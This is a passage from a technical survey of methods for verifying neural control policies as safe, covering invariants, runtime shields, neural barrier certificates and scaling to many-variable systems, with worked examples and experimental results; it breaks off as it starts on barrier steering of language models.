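Vinzent and colleagues tested the 2023 version on 27 policies for stacking blocks, solving sliding-tile puzzles and transporting packages over a bridge. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. With a limit of 12 hours per policy, the most successful configuration proved 14 policies safe, found unsafe runs for 6 and timed out on 7. The proofs took between 8.6 seconds and 11.7 hours. The time rose steeply with the number of blocks and often with the size of the network:

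| Task | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, policy ignores costs | 8.6 s | 13.4 s | 81.9 s |
| 6 blocks, policy ignores costs | 255 s | 281 s | 5,934 s |
| 8 blocks, policy ignores costs | 29,156 s | Timed out | Timed out |
| 4 blocks, policy considers costs | 370 s | 604 s | 25,082 s |

For comparison, the researchers translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose verification tool. None of nuXmv's algorithms proved any of the policies safe, but for three of the six unsafe policies, at least one algorithm found an unsafe run faster than the researchers' own method.

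If an action can fail at random, even a good policy may reach an unsafe state, and then no invariant can exclude that state. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, therefore calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. They tested 32 policies on modified versions of the same tasks, in which, for example, blocks might drop onto the table. The algorithm produced precise results within 12 hours for 16 of them. The probability of reaching an unsafe state was at least 0.95 for ten of these and between 0.17 and 0.41 for the other six. General probabilistic verification tools solved only one of the 32 cases.

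### Proving a simpler program and overriding the network

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) fits a simple program to the network's behaviour and proves an invariant for the program, which avoids analysing the network itself. It then uses the program and the invariant to override the network when necessary.

One example is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller has to keep upright. Its state is its angle η and angular velocity ω. The method runs candidate programs in simulation and adjusts their parameters to match the network's actions, with a large penalty for unsafe states. The resulting program applies the force −12.05η − 5.87ω.

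A solver then looks for a polynomial E that is positive in every unsafe state, is at most 0 in every starting state, and never increases during a step under the program. Such a function is called a barrier certificate, and the condition E ≤ 0 is an inductive invariant. The last requirement is stricter than necessary, because E ≤ 0 is preserved as long as no step goes from E ≤ 0 to E > 0.

If the solver cannot find one such polynomial that works for all starting states, the method tries again with a smaller region of starting states. It then fits more programs to the starting states that earlier proofs do not cover, until the invariants together include every starting state. The final program chooses its formula according to which invariant the current state satisfies.

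During a run, software called a shield predicts the state that the network's next action would lead to. If that state satisfies the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the program's action, which the proof guarantees will preserve the invariant.

A shield for the faulty payment policy could use the policy without "+ 3" as its program and 0 ≤ r ≤ b as its invariant. The shield would allow the first four reservations. At d = 0.625, the network would try to reserve 3.3125, and the shield would reserve 0.3125 instead. The shield would override every reservation after that, because the free money would stay below 6.

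Zhu and colleagues tested their method on 15 control tasks with 2 to 18 variables. The networks had two or three hidden layers with 200 to 500 neurons each, many more than those in the predicate abstraction experiments. For each task, the researchers simulated 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. The shield prevented every safety violation and increased the running time by 2.03% to 21.31%. In seven tasks, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows a selection of the results:

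| Task | Variables | Failures without shield | Interventions in 5 million steps | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.03% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% |

Even in the oscillator task, the shield intervened in fewer than 2% of steps. About a quarter of these interventions were unnecessary. The program alone would also have been safe, but it took longer to bring the system to a steady state in every task, and almost three times as long for the cart.

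The shielded system would be just as safe if the network's actions were random, although the shield would intervene more often, so none of this proves anything about the network itself. The system's safety depends on correctly predicting the next state. The pendulum model replaces some terms of the equations of motion with polynomial approximations and divides time into short steps. The method can allow for bounded disturbances, but someone has to estimate the bounds.

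The degree of the polynomial also limits the method. The search usually allowed terms up to degree 4. For the pendulum, it found no suitable invariant of degree 2 within two hours. Higher degrees allow less restrictive invariants, but for the platoon of eight cars, the search at degree 8 timed out too.

*Vancomycert* (2026) describes VerSAILLE, an approach that verifies the network itself. It starts from a control envelope, a set of permitted actions already proved safe in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. VerSAILLE turns the envelope into a condition on the network's outputs, and a network verifier checks that condition. If the network passes, the safety guarantee applies to it for runs of any length.

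The guard the harness previously enforced is an envelope of this kind. The first proof about the payment agent showed that 0 ≤ r ≤ b is inductive for every policy whose reservations satisfy 0 ≤ x ≤ b − r. The checker only has to confirm that the network meets this condition in every state with 0 ≤ r ≤ b. The policy that reserves half of the free money meets it, so that policy no longer needs the guard.

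### Safe for fifty steps or for all time

Many verifiers for neural controllers check safety for a fixed number of steps, without looking for an invariant. They start with a set of possible states and, at each step, calculate a set that contains all the successors of the previous one. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last step. The sets usually include states the system cannot reach, and this excess grows with each step. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) reports that such tools rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. It establishes safety for all time by combining proofs about the network with proofs about the physical system in a theorem prover.

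Akinwande and colleagues published CLIPPER, one of the most recent fixed-horizon tools, in September 2026. It applies branch-and-bound to the network and the physical system together to preserve the connections between successive steps. They tested it on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, with 2 to 12 variables and 10 to 50 steps. The required property holds in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved six of these in 0.5 to 865 seconds. It failed on the other two, a drone with 12 variables and a docking spacecraft with 4. The property does not hold in the remaining four problems, and for these CLIPPER only calculated the sets of reachable states. The longest proofs cover 50 steps and do not show that the property holds after that.

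The same calculation can produce an invariant. If every state in the next set already belongs to the current one, further steps reach no new states, so the current set is inductive. Whether this happens can depend on the initial set. With the safe payment policy, successive reservations from d = 100 leave 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and each value is new. But if the initial set contains every d from 0 to 100, the next set runs from 0 to 50 and lies inside the first. Starting from a larger set than the agent needs can therefore make the proof much easier, and a candidate learned from traces could supply such a set.

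### Repairing a policy that fails the check

If a verifier finds a possible violation, repairing the policy may require changing more than the last action before it. A car that is already too close to an obstacle may be unable to stop, so the policy has to brake earlier. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) presents ReachECO, a tool that searches for such changes. When the calculated sets include a possible violation, ReachECO tries other actions at that point. If none leads to a safe continuation, it goes back one step and tries again. It then looks for a single policy that incorporates all the changes it has found, and resumes verification from the earliest step they affect.

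ReachECO works with controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take the same action everywhere in a cell. In the experiments, these controllers were trained like neural networks but ran as digital circuits, without floating-point multiplication. ReachECO can therefore change the action in one cell and leave all the others unchanged. Retraining a conventional network to fix one failure could introduce new ones elsewhere.

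ReachECO repaired all five controllers tested for a car that has to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The sets of reachable states stopped growing within 200 steps, so the result is an inductive invariant and the car is safe for all time in the model. Verification and repair took 19 seconds on average when Kresse and colleagues specified only that the cars must not collide, and 2 seconds when they also supplied the exact set of states from which a collision was unavoidable. Repair also raised the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

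In a docking task, ReachECO certified three controllers, but only until the vehicle docks. In another task, a car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed the actions in 39 cells, which took 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. The simulated runs had almost never visited some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the original controller was unsafe there or the verifier's sets were too large.

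They consider handling systems with more variables the most important remaining challenge. Dividing each variable into only ten ranges gives 100 cells for two variables, but a trillion for the twelve variables of the drone on which CLIPPER failed.

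## Training a neural network as the invariant: barrier certificates

Dividing the state space into cells, as ReachECO does, becomes impractical beyond a few variables. A barrier certificate needs no cells because it uses a single function B to define the invariant as the set of states where B ≤ 0. Zhu and colleagues use polynomials for B, while a neural certificate uses a neural network that takes a state and returns one number. This network is separate from the policy and plays no part in choosing actions.

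*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the general method, which combines a proof rule with a certificate. The proof rule is a list of conditions on a function, together with a theorem that the system has a certain property if some function meets them. The certificate is a function that meets the conditions. A learner trains a network to meet them on sampled states, and a verifier checks whether it meets them on all states. Other proof rules cover other properties, such as program termination, for which the learner looks for a positive function that decreases at every step until the program stops.

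### The barrier conditions

The rule for safety has three conditions, which correspond to the three requirements for an inductive invariant:

| Requirement | Discrete time | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | B(s) ≤ 0 in every starting state | The same |
| Preservation | B(s′) ≤ B(s) for every step from a state with B(s) ≤ 0 | B is decreasing wherever B(s) = 0 |
| Safety | B(s) > 0 in every unsafe state | The same |

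For the payment agent with the safe policy, a network with two neurons is enough:

B(b, r) = ReLU(r − b) + ReLU(−r)

This function is 0 when 0 ≤ r ≤ b and positive everywhere else. Since 0 ≤ r ≤ b is the inductive invariant already proved for this agent, the function meets all three conditions.

A system in continuous time has no next state, so the preservation condition uses the rate at which B changes as the system moves. This rate is called the Lie derivative. If each variable xᵢ changes at the rate fᵢ(x), it is

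dB/dt = Σ (∂B/∂xᵢ) · fᵢ(x)

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) requires the barrier function B to be decreasing over time wherever B = 0. Suppose a driving policy steers a car back towards the centre of its lane, so that its distance x from the centre changes at the rate −x. The car starts at most 1 metre from the centre, and 2 metres or more is unsafe. The function B(x) = x − 1.5 proves the car is safe. To reach 2 metres, the car would have to move outwards through x = 1.5, where B = 0, but there B is falling at a rate of 1.5.

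*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) notes that a discrete-time system is safe if and only if it has a barrier certificate. For a safe system, the certificate B can be 0 in every reachable state and 1 everywhere else, but a network of a given size may be unable to represent this function.

### Certificates that may rise for a few steps

The discrete condition forbids B to rise even from −10 to −5. A k-inductive certificate relaxes it by allowing temporary increases. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use four conditions:

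- B(s) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B(s) > (k − 1)ε in every unsafe state.
- One step raises B by at most ε, from any state with B(s) ≤ (k − 1)ε.
- After k steps, B is no higher than before, from any state with B(s) ≤ 0.

A run starts with B ≤ 0 and returns to B ≤ 0 after every k steps. In between, B can rise at most k − 1 times, by at most ε each time, so it never reaches the values that mark unsafe states. With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, B could take the values −0.02, 0.06, −0.05, 0.03 and −0.06. This run leaves the set B ≤ 0 at every second step, but B never exceeds 0.1. The set B ≤ 0 is therefore not an inductive invariant, but the proof is still valid for runs of any length.

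Wooding and colleagues trained such a certificate with k = 2 for a system with two variables. When they tested it against the ordinary conditions, the solver found a violation near the state (0.639, −2). With the published, rounded coefficients, B rises there in one step from about −0.201 to −0.198. The system stays in the set B ≤ 0, but the increase is enough to invalidate an ordinary certificate.

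### A probability bound for random systems

If chance affects the next state, an unsafe state may be reachable but very unlikely. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, give the standard conditions for this case. B must never be negative, and for some number γ between 0 and 1:

- B(s) ≤ γ in every starting state.
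- B(s) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every state that is not unsafe, the expected value of B after one step is at most B(s).

The system then stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − γ. A quantity whose expected value never rises is called a supermartingale, and the bound follows from Ville's inequality. B behaves like a gambler's money in games that are fair or unfavourable. A gambler who starts with 5 cents and stops on reaching a dollar has at most a 5% chance of getting there, because a higher chance would make the average outcome worth more than 5 cents. Similarly, if γ = 0.05, the system has at most a 5% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

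The k-inductive version lets the expected value rise by up to c in one step if it does not rise over k steps. This weakens the bound to 1 − kγ − k(k − 1)c/2. With k = 2, γ = 0.05 and c = 0.01, the guaranteed probability falls to 89%.

These bounds can be far below the true probability. In one of Oumer and colleagues' examples, the state is a number that is halved at every step, with random noise of standard deviation 0.05 added. It starts between 2 and 2.3, and values from 1.6 to 1.9 are unsafe. The first step takes it to about 1.0 to 1.15, so only noise of at least nine standard deviations could put it in the unsafe range, and the system is almost certainly safe. But the best polynomial of degree 3 guarantees only a 0.6% probability of safety. Degree 6 raises this to 10.8%, and degree 10 to 38.9%. Combining three polynomials of degree 3 with 2-induction gives 39.5%. A weak bound may therefore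 be due to the choice of function rather than any danger in the system.

### Training a candidate and searching for counterexamples

The usual training procedure is a loop:

1. Sample states from the whole state space, and use the transition rule to calculate the successor of each.
2. Train the network to reduce a loss that measures how badly it violates the conditions on these samples.
3. Have a verifier search the whole state space for a violation.
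4. If it finds one, add that state to the samples and return to step 2. If it proves that there is none, the certificate is valid.

For an ordinary certificate, a simplified form of Wooding and colleagues' loss function is the sum of three averages:

- the average of ReLU(B(s) + η) over the starting states in the sample
- the average of ReLU(−B(s) + η) over the unsafe states in the sample
- the average of ReLU(B(s′) − B(s)) over all sampled states

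Each term is 0 when the sample meets the condition and grows with the size of the violation. The margin η is a small positive number that pushes B away from 0. The last average includes all samples because the region where B ≤ 0 is unknown in advance.

Suppose that the driving policy now acts in discrete steps and halves the distance x each time, with x between 0 and 3. The network is as simple as possible, B(x) = wx + c. The samples are 0 and 1 (starting states) and 2.5 and 3 (unsafe states), and the margin is 0.05. The candidate B(x) = 0.5x − 1.2 has a loss of exactly 0:

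- In the starting states, B is −1.2 and −0.7.
- In the unsafe states, it is 0.05 and 0.3.
- Halving x never raises B.

But the certificate is false, because B(2) = −0.2 and a distance of 2 metres is unsafe. A loss of 0 shows only that the samples meet the conditions, and no sample lay between 1 and 2.5.

The verifier searches for an unsafe x with 0.5x − 1.2 ≤ 0 and returns x = 2. With this state added, the loss is (0.2 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.083. Its derivative is −2/3 with respect to w and −1/3 with respect to c. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.15 changes w from 0.5 to 0.6 and c from −1.2 to −1.15. The new candidate, B(x) = 0.6x − 1.15, is at most −0.55 in every starting state and at least B(2) = 0.05 in every unsafe state, so the verifier accepts it.

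A larger margin could have prevented the error. With a slope of 0.5, B can fall by at most 0.25 between x = 2.5 and x = 2, so a value above 0.25 at x = 2.5 would have kept B positive at x = 2. A network with many inputs can be much steeper between samples, and training does not automatically limit its slope.

A valid certificate can also have a positive loss. For example, if the third average included a margin, the loss could never reach 0, because a car at x = 0 stays there and B cannot decrease. Wooding and colleagues note that the loss may not converge to 0 in practice, but that training with stricter conditions than necessary can still produce a function that meets the required conditions. Whether to accept B therefore depends on the verifier's result, whatever the loss.

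In a two-variable example, Wooding and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of four neurons on 1,000 samples, whose successors came from a model fitted to a single recorded run. The first candidate violated the conditions for both starting and unsafe states. They added 20 points near the counterexample and retrained at half the learning rate. The solver dReal, which handles functions such as sines and exponentials, then found no violation. Another of their two-variable examples took seven rounds.

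### How the loop differs from ICE

Like an ICE learner, a neural learner needs no label for a step that breaks preservation. The payment agent's candidate b ≥ 50 corresponds to B = 50 − b. On the pair (60, 20) → (40, 0), which refuted this candidate in ICE, B rises from −10 to 10, so the step adds a penalty of 20 to the neural loss before averaging. ICE requires the next candidate to satisfy the pair, whereas gradient descent only pushes B(40, 0) down and B(60, 20) up. The network's weights and the other samples determine which of the two values crosses 0.

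Training a neural network only reduces its average loss, so the retrained network may still violate a condition at the new counterexample, or break a condition that it previously met. The convergence theorems for ICE therefore do not apply to neural learners.

The neural learner also starts with hundreds or thousands of steps from across the state space, including states that no run visits, rather than collecting them as candidates fail. Recorded traces could contribute to this sample. As in ICE, though, they would not be enough on their own, because a function that is −1 everywhere would have no loss on a safe agent's traces.

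### Verification inside training

Kranzlmüller and colleagues replaced the sampled states with sets of states, so a loss of 0 proves that the candidate is a barrier certificate. For the car, the unsafe set is the interval from 2 to 3. The candidate 0.5x − 1.2 maps it to the interval from −0.2 to 0.3, and the loss penalizes the lower end, −0.2. The learner detects the error without a counterexample. For larger networks, the method uses bound propagation to calculate an interval containing all possible values of B.

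The preservation condition is harder to include because it applies where B = 0, and this boundary moves whenever the weights change. So in every round of training, the method splits the state space into pieces, discards those that provably contain no point with B = 0, and computes an upper bound on dB/dt for each remaining piece. If the loss reaches 0, all three conditions hold for every state in the relevant sets, but a valid certificate can have a loss above 0 if the bounds are loose.

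### When the proof shows only that a safe action exists

The certificates above apply to a fixed policy, and a valid one proves that the closed loop is safe. A control barrier function proves something weaker, namely that in every state of the chosen set, the system has at least one action available that keeps it there. The literature usually reverses the sign, so that the set consists of states where a function h is at least 0. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, require that the set contain no unsafe states and that every state in it satisfy

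max over all actions u of dh/dt + α·h ≥ 0

with a positive constant α. The best action must therefore keep h from falling faster than α·h. At the edge of the set, where h = 0, it must keep h from falling at all.

Suppose wind pushes the car outwards at 0.5 metres per second and steering can add any speed u between −1 and 1. The function h = 1.5 − x is a control barrier function for α = 1, because steering inwards at full speed always makes h rise. Even with this valid barrier function, a policy that always chooses u = 0 is unsafe, because it lets the wind carry the car out of its lane.

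Using the proof requires a safety filter that corrects the policy's actions during the run. Here the condition becomes u ≤ 1 − x, so the filter leaves u = 0 unchanged up to a distance of 1 metre. At 1.4 metres it requires an inward speed of at least 0.4, and at 1.5 metres it requires at least 0.5, which exactly cancels the wind. The filter resembles the shield of Zhu and colleagues, but it calculates a safe action from h instead of taking one from a separate program. Abate describes an alternative in which the learner trains a controller and its certificate together, so the certificate covers the actions the controller takes.

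*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) states that a control certificate exists if and only if some choice of actions can keep the system safe. Its existence doesn't show that a trained policy chooses those actions. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, found that researchers also build barrier functions into the rewards or losses used to train policies. A policy trained this way may violate the barrier conditions less often, but guaranteeing its safety still requires a verified certificate or a filter.

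### What verifiers have managed so far

ReLU networks are harder to use for continuous systems because they are made of linear pieces. Where the pieces meet, the network has no single slope, so dB/dt is undefined. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue et al., 2025) proves an exact condition that avoids this problem. With the sign convention used here, the set B ≤ 0 is invariant if and only if, for every linear piece that contains part of the set's boundary, dB/dt computed with that piece's slope is never positive at the boundary points in that piece.

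To find these pieces, their algorithm takes one point on each side of the boundary and repeatedly halves the line between them until it locates the boundary. It then moves from each piece to its neighbours along the boundary until it finds no new ones. This finds all the relevant pieces if the boundary is connected.

Because the condition is exact, a violation proves that the certificate is wrong, whereas earlier methods could only fail to confirm it. Ren and colleagues tested 24 certificates for systems with two to six variables, verifying 17 and refuting 7. The earlier method they compared against verified five, all for the two-variable system. A refutation rules out only the certificate tested, and a different one may still prove the system safe.

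Vertovec and colleagues extended linear bound propagation to the network's slopes. If their bounds are too loose to decide whether the condition holds in a region, they split it along its longest edge and try again. They verified control barrier functions for six systems with two to four variables in 1.7 to 2,147 seconds. The slowest case required more than three million regions.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested set-based training on 13 systems with two to nine variables, using ten random initializations for each. It produced a valid certificate every time. On a system with eight variables, training and proof together took 1.0 second on average. FOSSIL, a tool Abate helped develop, uses the loop of training and counterexamples. It took 47.7 seconds on the same system and succeeded in eight of ten attempts.

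| Work | Variables | Hidden layers of the certificate | Seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 2 | 64 + 64 neurons | 216 | Verified |
| Ren and colleagues | 3 | 96 + 96 neurons | 19,686 | Verified |
| Ren and colleagues | 6 | 8 + 8 neurons | 348 | Verified |
| Ren and colleagues | 6 | 12 + 12 neurons | 31,113 | Refuted |
| Vertovec and colleagues | 2 to 4 | 128 + 256 + 128 neurons | 145 | Verified |
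| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 2 | 5 + 5 neurons | 19.0 | Trained and verified |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 8 | None | 1.0 | Trained and verified |

The times come from different problems and computers, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They show, however, that the number of variables alone is a poor measure of difficulty. All of Kranzlmüller and colleagues' certificates for four or more variables were linear functions with no hidden layers, because a flat boundary was enough to separate the starting states from the unsafe ones. Their slowest case had only two variables, but its equations contained an exponential and a squared sine, and the certificate needed two hidden layers. In Ren and colleagues' six-variable system, increasing the certificate from 16 to 24 neurons made the check about 90 times slower.

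The systems are also simple. Vertovec et al. and Kranzlmüller et al. list equations that are mostly a few lines long, and none contains a neural policy. If a neural network controlled the agent, the verifier would have to bound the policy as well as the certificate.

### How the method fails

The chosen network may be too small to represent any certificate. For the payment agent, a linear function without hidden neurons cannot work, because its set B ≤ 0 would be everything on one side of a straight line. To exclude every state with b < 0, that line would have to be vertical, so the set would have the form b ≥ c for some c ≥ 0, and a large enough payment takes the state out of any such set. A network with two hidden neurons can represent a certificate. Similarly, a linear certificate never worked for the exponential system of Kranzlmüller and colleagues, even after 10,000 rounds of training,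 but a larger network succeeded. A failed search therefore does not show that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to decide whether to try a larger network.

The loop may also run forever. Wooding and colleagues let theirs run until the verifier accepts a candidate or someone stops it. Success can depend on the network's random initial weights. FOSSIL made ten attempts on the same safe system with six variables and found a certificate in only seven.

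A larger network makes a certificate more likely to exist but harder to check. Oumer and colleagues cite a case in which the search for certificates took about two minutes and the solver then ran for six hours without deciding whether they were valid. Such a timeout is not evidence that the system is unsafe, since in Vertovec and colleagues' experiments the solver dReal timed out on two networks that their own method verified in 25 and 145 seconds. Even when dReal finishes, its answer may be inconclusive, because it allows for a small numerical error and may report a violation that does not exist.

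Finally, a verified certificate may be useless because its safe set is too small. A network with h < 0 everywhere meets Vertovec and colleagues' conditions for a control barrier function across the whole state space, because its safe set is empty and there is nothing to check. To avoid this, Vertovec and colleagues use a training loss that rewards positive values of h in safe states, and the tanh activation function, which consistently gave the largest sets in their tests. Specifying starting states that the set must contain rules out an empty set, but the set may still be too small for the agent to do its job, as with a car that cannot overtake because it must stay within 10 centimetres of the centre of its lane.

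A filter can fail even with a reasonably large set. Kushwaha and Biron note that it may find no action that satisfies all its constraints, or may bring the system to a standstill before the system reaches its goal. In their view, the main obstacle to practical use is handling systems that have many variables or whose state the agent can only partly observe.

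## Systems with many dimensions: added structure and hidden states

Dividing each variable's range into ten intervals gives a million cells for 6 variables and 10²⁰ for 20. At a billion cells per second, a computer would need about 3,200 years to check 10²⁰ cells. Coarser cells barely help, because with 1,000 variables, splitting each range in two still gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells, or about 10³⁰¹.

The number of variables, the size of the policy network, and the size of the certificate network are separate sources of difficulty, so a technique that removes one can leave the others in place. For example, a heating system controlled by a huge neural network has few variables, but its policy is difficult to analyze. A road network may have thousands of variables and no neural policy.

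### Checking corners instead of cells

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, November 2026) shows how to avoid the growth in the number of cells for monotone systems. A system is monotone if raising some variables of the state or the input never lowers any variable of the next state. Road traffic often behaves this way, since more cars now mean at least as many cars later.

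Their smallest example has two road segments with car densities q₁ and q₂. One step changes them to

q₁′ = q₁ + 0.5 · (8.3 − F) and q₂′ = q₂ + 0.5 · (F − φ(q₂))

The inflow is 8.3. At most φ(q) = 10 · (1 − e^(−0.1q)) can leave a segment with density q, and at most 10 · (1 − (q₂/50)³) can enter segment 2. The flow F from segment 1 to segment 2 is the smaller of φ(q₁) and this second limit. Both densities start at 10 or less, and a density above 40 in either segment is unsafe.

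A run from (10, 10) levels off near 17.7 in both segments, so its trace might suggest the candidate q₁ ≤ 20 and q₂ ≤ 21. One simulator query is enough to prove that this candidate is inductive. From the upper corner, (20, 21), the next state is about (19.83, 20.94). The corner has the highest density in both segments, so by monotonicity no state in the box has a successor above (19.83, 20.94), and every successor stays in the box. The same argument works with one query for a thousand segments.

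A certificate B can describe sets that are not boxes. Alavi and colleagues require B itself to be monotone, and check each cell at its lower corner l and its upper corner u, whose successor is u′:

B(l) ≤ 0 ⇒ B(u′) ≤ 0

This covers every state x in the cell. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(l) ≤ 0, because l is no higher than x. The check then gives B(u′) ≤ 0. The successor of x is no higher than u′, so B is also at most 0 at the successor.

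The cells still have to be chosen well. Alavi and colleagues began with four: one for the starting states, one for all states with both densities up to 40, and two for the unsafe states. These four cells are too coarse for a one-step proof, because (40, 40) leads to about (41.7, 37.5), which is unsafe. Like b ≥ 0 for the payment agent, "both densities are at most 40" is an invariant but not inductive. An automatic procedure that repeatedly split the cells found a one-step certificate only after creating 103,000 cells. The box above shows that a well-placed boundary makes most of these cells unnecessary, and traces could help place it.

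Looking further ahead also helps. With a rule that compares states 100 steps apart, the original four cells were enough and the proof took 0.05 seconds, because the traffic jam at (40, 40) clears within 100 steps. The larger experiments used this kind of rule as well:

| System | Variables | Steps ahead | Samples | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 100 | 2 | 107 | 10.1 |
| Road traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 |
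| Oscillators in a power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 |

FOSSIL and an older method based on Lipschitz bounds (limits on how steeply a function can change) both solved the two-variable population model, but neither finished the three-variable version within 12 hours. They don't use monotonicity, so the comparison shows how much it helps.

The traffic proof covers any inflow between 0 and 7.5. In the oscillator system, the method trained a controller together with the certificate. Every oscillator has its own control input, which probably makes the task easier than one would expect with 13,659 variables. The size of the two networks hardly matters here, because the checks only evaluate them at corners and don't have to consider the cases of each neuron. But the controller also has to be monotone, which ordinary trained policies seldom are.

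The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- **The system is monotone.** This has to come from knowledge of the system, because no finite number of queries can establish it.
- **The unsafe set is upper closed,** meaning that raising a variable never makes an unsafe state safe. Too many cars on a road fit this description. A drone that must fly neither too high nor too low does not.
- **The simulator can start in any chosen state.** Ordinary logs contain no step from (40, 40).
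- **Training ends with a loss of exactly 0.** This may never happen.

The proof that the number of queries grows only linearly with the number of variables also assumes that the number of cells does not grow.

The payment agent is not monotone. A payment leaves less money when b is lower or r is higher, so it preserves order only if a lower balance ranks as "higher". The safe policy does not preserve that order, because it reserves less when the balance is lower. If a higher balance ranks as "higher" instead, reservations preserve order but payments no longer do. Cautious policies often cause this problem because they respond to danger by reducing it.

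Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone system, which separates the influences that raise a variable from those that lower it. Their experiments use only systems that are already monotone. An embedding that tracks an upper and a lower bound for each variable can lose the relationships between variables, as interval bounds did for the payment policy.

### Certificates composed from parts

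Many large systems consist of small parts that affect only their neighbours. Proving something about each part takes much less work than analysing the whole, but those proofs don't automatically show that the whole is safe, as in the example of the two payment agents with a shared account. *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (2026) makes the same point about physical systems and gives a condition under which the whole is safe. The condition limits how strongly the parts influence one another and has to hold only near the boundary of the safe set. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) uses a similar condition to combine barrier functions that it learns from data for each part.

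Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, show how such a condition works for a line of vehicles. A neural network Vᵢ measures how far vehicle i is from its desired state. After one step, its value must satisfy

Vᵢ′ ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ · Vⱼ + ψ · dᵢ

where j ranges over vehicle i and its neighbours, dᵢ is the size of any outside disturbance and ψ is a constant. The small-gain condition requires the factors γᵢⱼ for each vehicle to add up to at most 1 − ε, for some ε above 0.

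Suppose the factors are 0.5 for the vehicle itself and 0.4 for the one in front. They add up to 0.9, so without disturbances the largest deviation in the line shrinks by at least 10% per step, however many vehicles there are. With factors of 0.5 and 0.6, the inequality would allow the largest deviation to grow by up to 10% per step.

Vehicles with the same dynamics and the same arrangement of neighbours can share a certificate, so the checker only has to examine one of each kind. For 10 vehicles, sharing certificates reduced training and verification time from 1,773 to 1,108 seconds. For 50 vehicles it again took about 1,108 seconds, while training and checking every vehicle exceeded the four-hour limit. The time was also almost constant for drones in formation, at 1,200 seconds for 6 drones and 1,210 for 20.

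Zhou and colleagues prove string stability, which means that disturbances do not grow as they pass from one vehicle to the next. Two cars can still collide if the initial disturbance is larger than the gap between them, so string stability does not guarantee safety.

For monotone parts, *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* adds the local barrier functions. If the parts also meet a joint condition, the sum is a barrier certificate for the whole system. However, under its theorem, the system is unsafe only when every part is in its own unsafe set. Negative values from many safe parts can outweigh the positive value from one unsafe part, so a single congested road could go unnoticed.

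Composition helps most when each part has few neighbours. If every part affects every other, each local check involves all the variables again.

### Images and impossible states

An engineer can understand a counterexample given in densities and speeds, because those variables have a fixed meaning. Most combinations of pixel values, however, look like noise and correspond to no scene. Suppose the candidate invariant is "if the camera image shows a pedestrian, the throttle is at zero". No formula defines which images show a pedestrian, so a second network has to classify them. The checker can then return a noise image that this network classifies as a pedestrian and for which the policy accelerates.

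The payment agent's counterexample (10, 50) was also unreachable, but it showed that the condition r ≤ b was missing. A noise image doesn't indicate what condition to add, and excluding it leaves countless similar images.

A robot arm is a small-scale example of the problem. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) uses ten numbers to describe an arm: seven joint angles and three coordinates for the position of its hand. The angles determine where the hand is, so almost every combination of ten numbers is impossible. An exact geometric formula identifies the possible combinations, but no such formula exists for images, so a developer would have to train a model of what real images look like.

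Ravula and Ramesh train one such model, a variational autoencoder, for the arm. It compresses each valid state into seven numbers and reconstructs the state from them. During planning, a penalty keeps these numbers close to the region the training data occupy. This makes unrealistic states less likely but does not exclude them.

If a checker is limited to states that a learned model classifies as realistic, its proof covers only those states. The proof does not cover what the car does when it sees a real image that the model rejects, such as a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The checker will also produce meaningless counterexamples again if the model accepts too many unrealistic images.

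### Steering the hidden states of a language model

Another approach is to define the barrier over latent states, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, did this for language models. Their system, BarrierSteer, first published in February 2026, leaves the model's weights unchanged and works as follows:

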